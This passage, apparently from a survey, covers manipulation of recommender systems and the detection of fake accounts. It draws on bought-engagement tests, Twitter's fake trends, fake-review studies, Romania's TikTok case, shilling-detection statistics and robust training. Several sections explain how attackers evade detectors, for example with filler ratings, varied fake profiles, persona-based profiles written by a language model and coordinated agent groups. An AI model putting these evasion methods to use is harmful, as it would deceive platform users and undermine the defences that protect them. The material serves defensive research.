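Most of the poisoning experiments described so far used copies of old datasets, so they provide little evidence of how often people attack real recommenders. There is plenty of evidence from live platforms on whether people can buy fake activity and whether platforms remove it. There is much less on whether fake activity changes rankings, and even less on whether those changes affect what people buy, believe or vote for.

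### Buying engagement from 30,000 fake accounts

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested platforms since 2019 by buying fake engagement and checking how much of it stays up. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the 2025 test, in which the researchers registered 28 accounts across seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. They ordered engagement from ten commercial providers, who delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The researchers traced this activity to 30,011 accounts.

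They report a cost of €252 but give the same figure for a separate test with advertisements, so the figure may apply to only one of the two tests. Ten cryptocurrency payments to the providers totaled about $230, so the actual cost was probably in the low hundreds.

The team counted the remaining engagement after four weeks and the remaining accounts after five:

| Platform | Engagement left, 2024 test | Engagement left, 2025 test | Accounts removed, 2025 test |
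|---|---|---|---|
| X | 61.9% | 43.4% | 82% |
| YouTube | 78.7% | 56.2% | 55% |
| TikTok | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 99.3% | 70.4% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93.5% | 79.4% | 39% |
| Instagram | 98.6% | 84.0% | 22% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% | 55% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both TikTok figures, one of which is presumably a misprint.) Every platform in both tests improved. On average, platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from about 13% in 2024, although VKontakte and X raised that average a lot.

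VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the accounts used for manipulation but left 70% of their engagement in place. If its recommender still counts that engagement, an attack can keep working after its accounts are deleted.

Accounts are also cheap to buy. The average price was 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 8.6 cents for a Facebook account and 71.5 cents for a VKontakte account. Ten thousand accounts would therefore cost €80 on Instagram and €860 on Facebook, though keeping them active and plausible would cost more. When the team opened new accounts automatically, Facebook and Bluesky suspended them immediately, while TikTok and YouTube did not require a CAPTCHA.

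Payment records also provide some evidence of demand. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments to one provider, apparently based in Russia, and found that a single cryptocurrency address had received about $265,000 in 26 months. Its income fell sharply after the election year of 2024, but the fake accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams, commercial offers and other non-political material.

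The experiment did not measure whether the fake likes put the posts in front of more people. A platform can leave a like visible but ignore it when ranking posts, which keeps the seller from learning that the account was caught. Survival rates could therefore overstate the effect on recommendations. They could also understate it, since a burst of likes might lift a post on the first day and disappear by the fourth week. In this test, about three-quarters of the orders arrived within 72 hours.

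### Why removal figures don't show prevalence

TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 (Arab News, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, 2026) and 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Associated Press of Pakistan, *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*). The figures for Facebook were 692 million in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

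TikTok's count of removed fake accounts fell by 42% in one quarter. Fewer people may have tried to create them, or TikTok may have stopped more at registration or missed more. If somebody uses a script to open a million Facebook accounts and Facebook deletes them within minutes, Facebook's count rises by a million even though no user ever saw the accounts. The count doesn't include accounts that go unnoticed, such as 500 run by a careful operator.

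Definitions also affect the count. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-ups the company blocks every day, so better blocking would lower the reported number. It also counts personal profiles for businesses or pets as fake.

Meta's estimate of how many fake accounts remain is more useful. Meta estimated that they made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. If two billion people use Facebook on a given day, 5% is 100 million accounts, less than a tenth of the number removed in that quarter. Most of the removed accounts therefore can't have lasted long. The estimate depends on Meta's ability to recognise fake accounts, which outsiders can't check.

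Neither number measures how many accounts try to influence a recommender. Platforms report organised campaigns separately, as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that it had disrupted six such networks in the first half of 2026, originating in Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan. These networks are the closest match to the attackers in most threat models, but the count includes only those that Meta found and chose to count as networks.

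Estimates from outside the platforms have different problems. NATO StratCom COE's *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025* (2025) found statistical signs of coordination in about 7.9% of the interactions it tracked on ten platforms. The search was for influence operations aimed at NATO, Ukraine, the EU and the United States, subjects that probably attract more manipulation than cookery or football. The figure also isn't a measure of fake activity, because genuine supporters of a cause coordinate too.

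### Tests that moved real rankings

A few researchers have tested whether fake activity changes what a live service recommends. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues attacked YouTube, Amazon and Google Search through the victim's own browser, without opening fake accounts. When someone visits an attacker's web page, hidden code makes the browser request certain videos, product pages or searches in the background. If the visitor is logged in, the service adds these requests to their history and personalises its results accordingly. The researchers could make a new video, an unpopular product or a low-ranking website more prominent for that person.

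This attack has to reach its victims one at a time. It has also been harder since 2020, when Google's Chrome browser began withholding a site's login cookies from hidden requests of this kind by default, although sites can opt out.

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes attacks on lists that everyone sees, such as "people who viewed this also viewed". A simple version of such a list ranks items by how many visitors looked at both pages. Suppose the last product on a tent's list shares 60 visitors with the tent, and a saucepan shares 40. Software that opens the tent's page and then the saucepan's, 21 times over, raises the saucepan's count to 61 and puts it on the list. Getting onto a best-seller's list would reach more people but take more fake visits, so the researchers used optimisation to divide a limited number of visits between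 pages. They demonstrated the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

These experiments show that the attacks were feasible, but not that anyone else was using them. The best evidence of actual use comes from Twitter's list of trending topics. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) found groups of accounts that posted the same phrase at the same time and then deleted the posts almost immediately. Twitter's software registered the burst but ignored the deletions, so the phrase entered the trends list, where real users saw it and began to discuss it.

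Elmas and colleagues found more than 19,000 fake trends on Twitter, promoted by over 108,000 accounts. Some of those accounts belonged to real people whose logins the attackers had obtained. Fake trends made up at least 20% of the top ten worldwide and at least 47% of the top five each day in Turkey. These figures are minimums and cover only one method of attack. The evidence is unusually good because the trends list was public, so the researchers could see that the attacks had succeeded. Twitter acknowledged the weakness when the researchers reported it but had not fixed it by the time they published.

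Personalised feeds leave no such public record, so in 2021 Andrew Patel of the security company F-Secure ran an experiment on his own models. He trained collaborative filtering models on real Twitter data, added retweets between chosen accounts and retrained them. A small number of extra retweets was enough to make a model recommend the promoted accounts. Patel's models were much simpler than Twitter's and had no spam filter. Twitter, now X, has since rebuilt its "For You" feed around a transformer, so the result may not carry over. There is little public information on whether eBay, Yelp or LinkedIn changed their systems in response to the co-visitation attack.

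### Fake reviews and what people buy

Among commercial forms of manipulation, fake reviews have the best causal evidence. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A recruit typically buys the product and leaves a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the purchase. Because Amazon sees a real purchase from a real customer, these reviews are much harder to detect than random ratings from a new account.

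Products whose sellers bought reviews gained more reviews and a higher average rating, but only for a short time. That alone does not show that the reviews raised sales, because sellers might buy them when they are also advertising or cutting prices. To separate these effects, the researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy that altered the products' ratings independently of the sellers' other plans. They concluded that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that sellers mostly bought reviews for poor products rather than for good ones that had trouble getting noticed.

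*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which about 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Participants who saw fake positive reviews for the worst product chose it more often. The researchers estimate the harm to shoppers at about 12 cents for every dollar spent, and a warning about fake reviews reduced it by 44%.

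The 12 cents applies only to people shown fake reviews of a bad product in that shop, so it can't be multiplied by Amazon's revenue. These results should also be treated with caution as evidence on recommenders, because on the real Amazon a better rating may both persuade shoppers directly and move the product up the page. The sales study measures the two effects together and the mock shop measures only the first, so it is still unclear how much of the damage comes from the product's higher ranking.

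### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

The most consequential allegation of recommender manipulation so far concerns Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate little known weeks earlier, won the first round of the presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) reports that intelligence services alleged a €1 million campaign using 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts, with none of the money declared as campaign spending. On 6 December the constitutional court unanimously annulled the result. The court relied partly on the intelligence findings, which described Russian influence operations, according to Albert's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024).

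The alleged campaign did not rely only on fake accounts. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) summarises preliminary evidence from journalists and intelligence agencies, which covers three tactics:

- Coordinated accounts posted fake engagement and triggered TikTok's search recommendations.
- Small influencers took part in an undisclosed campaign that described an ideal candidate without naming one.
- Supporters used the coins and gifts that viewers can send during livestreams to fund political promotion.

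The influencers were real people with real followers, so a system that looks for fake profiles would not catch them, even though their posts could affect the same ranking.

TikTok reported more manipulation as its investigation went on. It first said it had found no covert operation related to the election, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*. On 6 December TikTok (2024) disclosed a network of 78 accounts, with 1,781 followers in total, that had promoted Georgescu. On 17 December it reported 4,453 accounts run from Turkey, and by 7 January 2025 it had banned another 22,764 that it considered part of the same network. TikTok did not know who had paid a seller of fake engagement to post comments from these accounts.

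That makes 27,217 accounts, close to the 25,000 in the intelligence allegation. But TikTok said this network mainly promoted AUR, a far-right party, and supported Georgescu to a lesser extent. In February 2026, Republicans in the US House of Representatives published a report that cites internal TikTok documents. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok had told Romania and the Commission that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of the alleged 25,000-account network. A Commission spokesperson called the lawmakers' claims "completely absurd and unfounded", as European Interest's *In a harsh response to the US* reported. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said the report's passages on Romania could not replace a legal assessment.

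There is little doubt that somebody paid for fake activity around the election, but how much of it served Georgescu and who was behind it are disputed. Its effect on TikTok's rankings is more uncertain. The accounts in the large network had about three followers each, so hardly anyone would have seen their own posts. But if TikTok's recommender treated their comments as signs of interest, it could have shown the videos they commented on to more people. TikTok has reported the accounts it removed but not how many extra views they produced.

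Independent researchers found suspicious patterns that could have other explanations. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) documents a surge in activity before the vote, but a candidate's growing popularity would also cause one. Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support* points to an account in Georgescu's name that gained 15,000 followers immediately after its creation on 26 November. By then he had won the first round, and people had searched Google for his name nearly two million times on election night alone, so some of the followers may well have been real.

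The evidence is weakest on the campaign's effect on votes. Estimating that effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the extra videos. Comparing TikTok users with everyone else would not isolate it, since the two groups may have differed in politics before the campaign began. A sudden policy change made it possible to measure the effect of fake reviews, but nothing similar happened in this case.

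On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) says the proceedings cover coordinated or automated manipulation of TikTok's recommender systems and its policies on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission is examining whether TikTok managed the risk properly, and does not have to prove that manipulation decided the election.

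The investigation was still under way in October 2026, when a Commission spokesperson told Romanian journalists that it was also drawing on every later election in Europe. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission was still requesting information from TikTok and analysing the declassified documents. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In a separate case against TikTok, the Commission issued preliminary findings on 6 November 2026 about the "For You" feed and mental health.

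### What an outside audit cannot see

Researchers usually audit a feed by opening accounts, giving each a different viewing history and recording what the platform recommends. *The Great Data Standoff* and similar work focus instead on getting the platforms' own data through the Digital Services Act. Audit accounts can reveal a pattern, such as the one described in the title of *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), but not its cause. An auditor would see the same list of videos whether the feed leaned one way because of the company's design, because that side's videos attracted more genuine interest, or because somebody bought engagement.

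Only the platform can make the comparison needed to separate these explanations. TikTok could take its logs from November 2024, delete everything the 27,217 accounts did, run the ranking again and count how many views the candidates' videos would have lost. Even that would miss the genuine users who engaged with a video only because the fake comments had helped it reach them. Outsiders don't have the logs, the model or the company's list of suspected accounts, and a platform has reason not to publish that list because attackers could use it to learn which accounts had escaped detection.

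Outsiders could learn more by injecting fake engagement themselves, as the Riga team did, and measuring the change in reach. This breaks most platforms' rules and, if it works, deceives real users. The team used only its own non-political posts, so its results are weak evidence of how well platforms defend an election campaign.

Findings also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) concludes that earlier results are hard to reproduce and hold only for a short time. If a platform changes its ranking between an attack and an audit, researchers test a system that the attackers never faced. Better access to data would help, but Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) notes that the Commission issued preliminary findings on that too in October 2025, as part of its other TikTok case. Until outsiders can get historical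 data on both exposure and removed accounts, only the companies can say how far a known campaign moved their rankings.

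## How well can fake accounts be detected?

Fake accounts can change recommendations only if their ratings or clicks reach the training data, so platforms try to find them first. Some detectors compare one account's ratings with everyone else's, some look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and others learn from examples of past attacks. Platforms can also check the device, phone number or person behind an account. These methods catch many careless attackers. But if a careful attacker has only a few hundred accounts on a large platform, most of the accounts a typical detector flags will belong to real people.

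### Statistics on a single profile

An attacker usually has to give the target item an unusual rating, often on an item that few people have rated. A statistic called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) looks for this combination. Williams (2006) gives the formula for a user *u*:

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u} \sum_i \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar{r}_i|}{n_i}$$

*N<sub>u</sub>* is the number of items the user has rated, *r̄<sub>i</sub>* is an item's mean rating, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is how many ratings it has. Here are Ana, from the imaginary film site, and a fake account that promotes film T and rates other films near their means:

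| Film | Number of ratings | Mean | Ana | Fake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 4.2 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 400 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| T | 10 | 2.0 | – | 5 |

Ana's score is (0.0008 + 0.00125 + 0.016) / 3, or about 0.006. The fake account's score is (0.0002 + 0.00125 + 0.004 + 0.3) / 4, or about 0.076, which is about 13 times as high. Nearly all of the fake account's score comes from T.

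But a genuine user with Ana's ratings who loved T would score 0.080, slightly more than the fake. Williams found that general statistics like this one can't separate fake profiles from unusual genuine ones, especially when the profiles are short.

The attacker can also lower the fake account's score by having it rate more popular films. With another 46, each adding about 0.0005 to the sum, its RDMA falls to 0.0066, close to Ana's. Adding more fake accounts can also lower the score. Suppose 99 more give T a 5, each with its own filler films. T's mean rises to about 4.7, and the original fake account's score drops to 0.002. An honest user with Ana's other ratings who gave T a 2 would now score 0.011 and look more suspicious than the fake account.

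### Accounts that resemble one another

Attackers usually need several accounts, so detectors can also look for similarities between them. Williams describes one statistic that measures how closely a profile matches its nearest neighbours, and another that counts how many suspicious profiles appear to share the same target. A single profile may fit a known attack pattern by coincidence, but coincidence probably doesn't explain a thousand such profiles that all promote the same film.

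Williams used both of these statistics as inputs to a classifier trained on labelled examples. In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta (2007) looked for methods that needed no labels, because existing detectors raised too many false alarms and required a lot of training data. Mehta and Nejdl (2009) developed this approach further in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, using principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a large table.

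The method first puts all users' ratings on a common scale and calculates how strongly each pair of users varies together. It then extracts the few patterns, or components, that account for most of this shared variation. One component might separate people who like horror films from people who avoid them. Every user *u* has a weight *c<sub>uk</sub>* in each component *k*, and the detector adds up the squares:

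$$\text{score}_u = \sum_{k=1}^{3} c_{uk}^2$$

A genuine user with weights of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 scores 0.0035, the sum of the squared weights. A fake profile with random filler films follows none of the main patterns closely, so its weights might be 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, for a score of 0.00002. Fake profiles generated the same way tend to have the lowest scores, which the detector flags. The operator has to guess the size of the attack to decide how many profiles to flag.

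Looking for accounts that resemble one another works best on fakes made from a single template. In 2009, Cheng and Hurley presented an early way to evade this kind of detection by varying the fake profiles. Real users can also resemble one another, for example when a class of students rates the films on its syllabus, so the method may flag them as fakes.

### Graphs and timing

A graph detector represents users and items as points and ratings as lines between them. One common method starts with a few suspicious ratings and spreads suspicion along the lines, so an account becomes more suspicious if it rates the same items as other suspicious accounts.

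Feng, Yang and colleagues, in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (2026), built a more elaborate detector called STOP for small, well-disguised attacks. It works in four steps:

1. The software summarises each user in five numbers, such as how much they rate and how they rate popular and unpopular items. It connects any two users who have rated enough of the same items.
2. It sets aside users who have little in common with likely attackers, so that the few fakes make up a larger share of what remains.
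3. It removes weak connections, which are probably coincidences, and analyses strong and moderate ones separately.
4. It learns the region in which genuine users fall and flags accounts that lie too far from its centre.

Graph detectors can fail badly on an attack they were not designed for. Mao and colleagues tested a detector that spreads suspicion through the graph on their IndirectAD attack. The detector's AUC for telling fake accounts from genuine ones never exceeded 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but an operator with no labelled fakes could not have known to reverse it.

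The timing of ratings provides separate evidence of fake accounts. Williams notes that an account that enters 100 ratings in one minute is almost certainly automated, and that a sudden burst of identical ratings can expose a target item. However, a film's release or a mention on television can also cause a burst. Attackers can avoid causing a burst by spreading their ratings over several months, but they then have to maintain the accounts and wait for the benefit.

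### Checking the account instead of the ratings

Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when someone gains influence by running many identities that pass as separate people. Software can invent ratings for almost nothing, but phones, numbers and bank cards cost money. Checking for them also has a cost for honest users:

| Check | How attackers get round it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
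| Device | Racks of cheap phones, or software that imitates them | Families and library visitors share devices, and recognising a device means tracking it |
| Network address | Rented connections in ordinary homes | A university or mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address |
| Phone number | Services that rent numbers for a single text message | Some people have no number of their own, or have good reason not to give it |
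| Payment | Prepaid cards, or real purchases that the seller refunds | People without a card are shut out, and others lose their privacy |
| Proof of one person per account | Stolen documents, or real people who sell or rent their accounts | People without documents are shut out, and anonymous users have to trust whoever checks their identity |

People who hand over personal details for a security check also risk having them misused or stolen. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty in the United States for targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security. In October 2025, Discord said a breach at a contractor may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

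These checks can still make attacks less profitable. At the average prices in NATO StratCom's 2025 test, 500 ready-made accounts would cost between €4 on Instagram and about €358 on VKontakte. Even €358 is not much for a seller with a successful product, but it might deter someone promoting an item worth a few euros. A platform can also limit the more intrusive checks to accounts that already look suspicious, so most people never have to complete them.

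### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 500 of them fake. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine users sounds accurate. It finds 475 fakes, but it also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 genuine users. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{475}{475 + 9{,}995} \approx 4.5\%$$

Finding all 500 fakes would raise this only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

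| Genuine users wrongly flagged | Number of people | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 83% |

The same detector would do much better against ordinary spam. If 5% of accounts were fake, which is roughly Meta's recent estimate for Facebook, 83% of the accounts it flagged would be fake, even with a 1% false-alarm rate. A platform can therefore be good at removing fake accounts in general but poor at finding a small group that promotes one product.

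A second check on the flagged accounts can help. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) picks out suspicious users with behavioural rules that need little computation, then uses a language model to judge whether the items each one chose make sense together, based on their titles and descriptions. If a second check also caught 95% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine users, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 451 fakes and 100 genuine users would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes probably overlap. For example, an account shared by a household can have both unusual statistics and a strange mixture of purchases.

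Platforms can also limit a flagged account's influence without banning it. Williams describes a recommender that multiplies a user's similarity to others by 1 minus the probability that the user is an attacker. Removing flagged profiles from the calculation altogether worked better in Williams' tests. But removing a genuine user's profile harms other users even if the account stays open, because people with unusual tastes rely on the ratings of others like them.

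### Results on synthetic attacks

Feng and colleagues tested STOP and five other detectors on MovieLens, FilmTrust and Douban data. They added fake profiles from seven kinds of attack, from the old random and bandwagon templates to recent ones that use neural networks to imitate real users. The attacks ranged from 0.35% to 1.65% of users. The table gives each detector's worst and best results, averaged over fake profiles of different lengths where the attack allowed it:

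| Detector | What it uses | Fakes caught | Genuine users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BAG | Votes from 15 neural networks | 94–100% | 0–12.5% |
| CoDetector | User vectors and shared ratings | 20–100% | 0–10% |
| DegreeSAD | Popularity of the items rated | 13–100% | 0–10% |
| FAP | Suspicion spread from known fakes | 20–100% | 0–5.3% |
| GAD | A graph neural network | 60–100% | 0–8.8% |
| STOP | The four steps above | 71–100% | 0–1% |

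STOP was the best of the six on this test. It caught at least 97% of fakes in every case except one, which had only six fake accounts. CNN-BAG caught nearly as many, but at its worst it would flag about 125,000 of a million genuine users.

STOP's false-alarm rate is zero in most tests, but the datasets are too small to show that it would stay at zero on a large platform. The MovieLens data has about 6,000 users. A rate of 0.04% would round to zero in the results, but on a platform with a million users it would mean about 400 false alarms, nearly as many as the 500 fakes. The researchers assume that the original datasets contain no fake accounts, and acknowledge that this is questionable. STOP's second step requires a rough idea of what attackers look like, which an operator facing a new attack may not have.

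Feng and colleagues reduced the number of fake accounts on Douban to find the smallest attack STOP could detect. With six fakes, STOP missed one attack type completely. With three, it missed four, because there were too few accounts to form a pattern. They argue that such small attacks do little damage, but they measured damage by how well the recommendations matched users' real tastes. An attack can promote one item without making the rest of the list noticeably worse, so their result is weak evidence that three fake accounts are harmless.

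### Results on real data without labels

In their 2026 survey of attacks and defences, Feng and colleagues complain that detection research rarely uses real data without labels for the fake accounts. According to *Meet trick with trick*, which presents another detector for small attacks, defenders also have very little prior knowledge in real settings.

STOP flagged 10 or 11 accounts in each of four unlabelled samples of a million ratings, taken from Amazon books, Amazon films and television, the restaurant site Dianping and the shop JD. Nobody knows how many of these accounts were fake or how many fakes STOP missed, so its accuracy on these samples could not be calculated.

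The researchers looked for supporting evidence in the reviews instead. One flagged JD customer had written "Sure" six times in a review and padded others with punctuation, which looks suspicious. Other cases are much less convincing. A flagged Amazon reader gave 14 of 22 books full marks with brief praise, and gave one book a low rating while wishing for a better ending. The researchers treat this contrast as a sign of manipulation, but plenty of genuine readers write like that. They acknowledge that the patterns may have innocent explanations and that a platform would have to check its own logs. The detector also found almost the same number of suspects on very different sites, which may reflect its settings more than the sites themselves.

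Researchers can get better evidence by buying fake activity, because they then know which accounts are fake. In NATO StratCom's 2025 test, platforms removed about half of the bought accounts within five weeks. That share is much lower than most of STOP's detection rates. The comparison is rough, though, because the bought accounts did not have to rate items and the platforms may have chosen to leave some in place. The test also couldn't measure how many genuine users the platforms removed by mistake.

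### What attackers can disguise

Recent attacks target particular detection signals. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate fake users with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Their method rewards variety among the fakes, which makes detectors that look for near-copies less effective. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, generate fake profiles for recommenders that use information besides ratings, and take that information into account.

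A language model can first write a persona, such as a retired teacher who gardens and reads crime novels, and then choose purchases and write reviews to suit her. Such a profile would probably pass a check like SemanticShield's more often than one with random filler items, because its items would make sense together. SemanticShield also did well on attack methods that were not in its training data, but that doesn't show how well it would detect profiles designed to evade it.

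Each persona still needs a device, a network connection and perhaps a phone number, and an attacker who reuses these for 50 personas can lose them all at once. The personas also have to promote the same target. In IndirectAD, every fake account pairs the target with a trigger item, and Mao and colleagues found that a simple detector based on which items occur together reached an AUC of 0.72 against ten such accounts. When only three of the ten contained the pair, the AUC fell to 0.61, about the same as for the older attack by Tang and colleagues, but the share of users who saw the target also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

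Attackers do not always have to give up that much. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a coordinating agent to direct a group of other agents, which switch roles during the attack. With the same budget, this attack promoted items better than earlier attacks and made several standard detectors less effective. Feng and colleagues have not yet tested STOP on coordinated attacks.

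Attackers can also pay real people to post false ratings. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, give the example of a company that recruits people online to do this for a small fee. These recruits have their own phones, addresses and shopping histories, so they would pass even a perfect identity check. If the same recruits take several jobs, a platform may notice that people with little else in common keep buying and praising the same obscure products.

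## Can a recommender withstand undetected manipulation?

Some false ratings will get past any detector, especially those from people paid to submit them. In their survey, Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish defences that filter out poisoned data from defences that train the recommender to withstand it.

A platform can train its model to tolerate disturbances, take a vote among many models, or make accounts earn their influence. All three can weaken an attack, but the mathematical guarantees either hold against only a few fake accounts or require the platform to ignore much of what genuine new users contribute.

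### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training began in image recognition, where tiny changes to a photograph could make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers made classifiers more reliable by training them on altered photographs. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He et al., 2018) adapted this method to recommenders. A user's ID can't be altered slightly, because it is only a label and changing it gives a different user. The paper instead altered the vectors that represent users and items.

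Their method builds on Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns from pairs made up of an item the user chose and an item she did not. The ranking error *L* is high when the chosen item fails to score well above the other. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \left[ L(\Theta) + \lambda L(\Theta + \Delta) \right]$$

*Θ* stands for all the user and item vectors, and *Δ* for a change to them no larger than *ε*. In each step, the software finds the *Δ* that increases the ranking error most, then adjusts the vectors to keep the error low both with and without that change. The number *λ* sets the weight given to the error with the change.

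In the imaginary shop, Ana's vector is (2, 0.5), and the tent scores 2.85 points more than the saucepan. Moving her vector a distance of 0.5 in the direction (1, 1) leaves that lead unchanged, but moving it the same distance in the direction (−1, 1) cuts the lead to 1.51. Adversarial training searches for changes like the second move and adjusts the model to keep the tent well ahead despite them.

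On data from the location service Gowalla, the worst change of a given size cut ranking quality by 21.2%, while a random change of the same size cut it by 1.6%. Adversarial training makes a model much less fragile. In *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) cite a test in which this training reduced the drop in ranking quality from 26.3% to 2.9%. However, the software estimates the worst change in a single step. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) uses several smaller steps, which can find more damaging changes of the same size.

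All these tests changed the vectors directly. An attacker with fake accounts instead has to enter clicks and wait for the platform to retrain the model. If the fake accounts move the vectors only slightly, a model trained this way will probably still rank the tent first for Ana, but this isn't guaranteed. The training data also includes the fake profiles, so training pushes the model to rank the target item highly for fake users who may closely resemble her.

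### Results against fake accounts

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a given attack affects only a minority of users, mostly those whose past behaviour the model fits closely. When a model fits a user's behaviour closely, it is also more likely to have learned the false patterns that fake accounts built around that user. Their method, vulnerability-aware training (VAT), changes these users' vectors more than other users' during training.

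They tested VAT with fake accounts equal to 1% of users and five target items that nobody would otherwise have seen. The table gives the average share of genuine users who found a target item in their top 50:

| Data and model | Attack | No defence | He and colleagues' method | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | Bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.101% |
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | Huang and colleagues' | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.028% |
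| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | Tang and colleagues' | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.103% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | Bandwagon | 1.286% | 1.052% | 0.694% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | Huang and colleagues' | 0.451% | 0.370% | 0.365% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | Tang and colleagues' | 1.761% | 1.139% | 0.927% |

VAT did better than no defence in every test. On Gowalla, Tang et al.'s attack used about 300 fake accounts and got each item recommended to about 73 people without a defence and 31 with VAT. The defence from He et al. sometimes did worse than no defence. On a news dataset, it raised the success rate of a random attack from 0.032% to 0.083%.

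Neither method reduced accuracy in these tests. Without an attack, the hit ratio for places that users actually visited rose on Gowalla from 11.4% to 13.1% with He and colleagues' method and to 13.4% with VAT. On Yelp, VAT raised it from 3.8% to 4.1%. Accuracy probably improved because the added disturbances corrected the ordinary model's overfitting to its training data. A better-tuned ordinary model might gain less.

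Robust training usually makes image classifiers less accurate. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a simplified recommender with one item, a round of adversarial training leaves a smaller error than an ordinary round, with or without fake users, as long as the changes made in adversarial training are small relative to the users' vectors. But the proof compares models after the same number of rounds, so the adversarial model may just be learning faster.

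The proof also suggests that users with longer vectors can tolerate larger changes. The researchers used this in a method called PamaCF, which they report cut the average success of attacks by 44.9% compared with the best earlier defence. Xie and colleagues tested PamaCF and two other defences against ordinary and sharpness-aware attacks, and PamaCF reduced hit ratios by only 3% to 19%. Even a perfect defence would not have brought these ratios to zero, because users would have seen some of the target films anyway.

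Tests like these may overstate how well a defence works if the attacker ignores it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, point out that in most attacks, the attacker plans the fake profiles as though the platform had no defence. VAT held up when Huang and colleagues' attack took it into account. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues could not adapt Tang and colleagues' attack in the same way, and that attack was the most successful in most of their tests without a defence. Mao and colleagues left the question of how well robust training withstands IndirectAD to future work.

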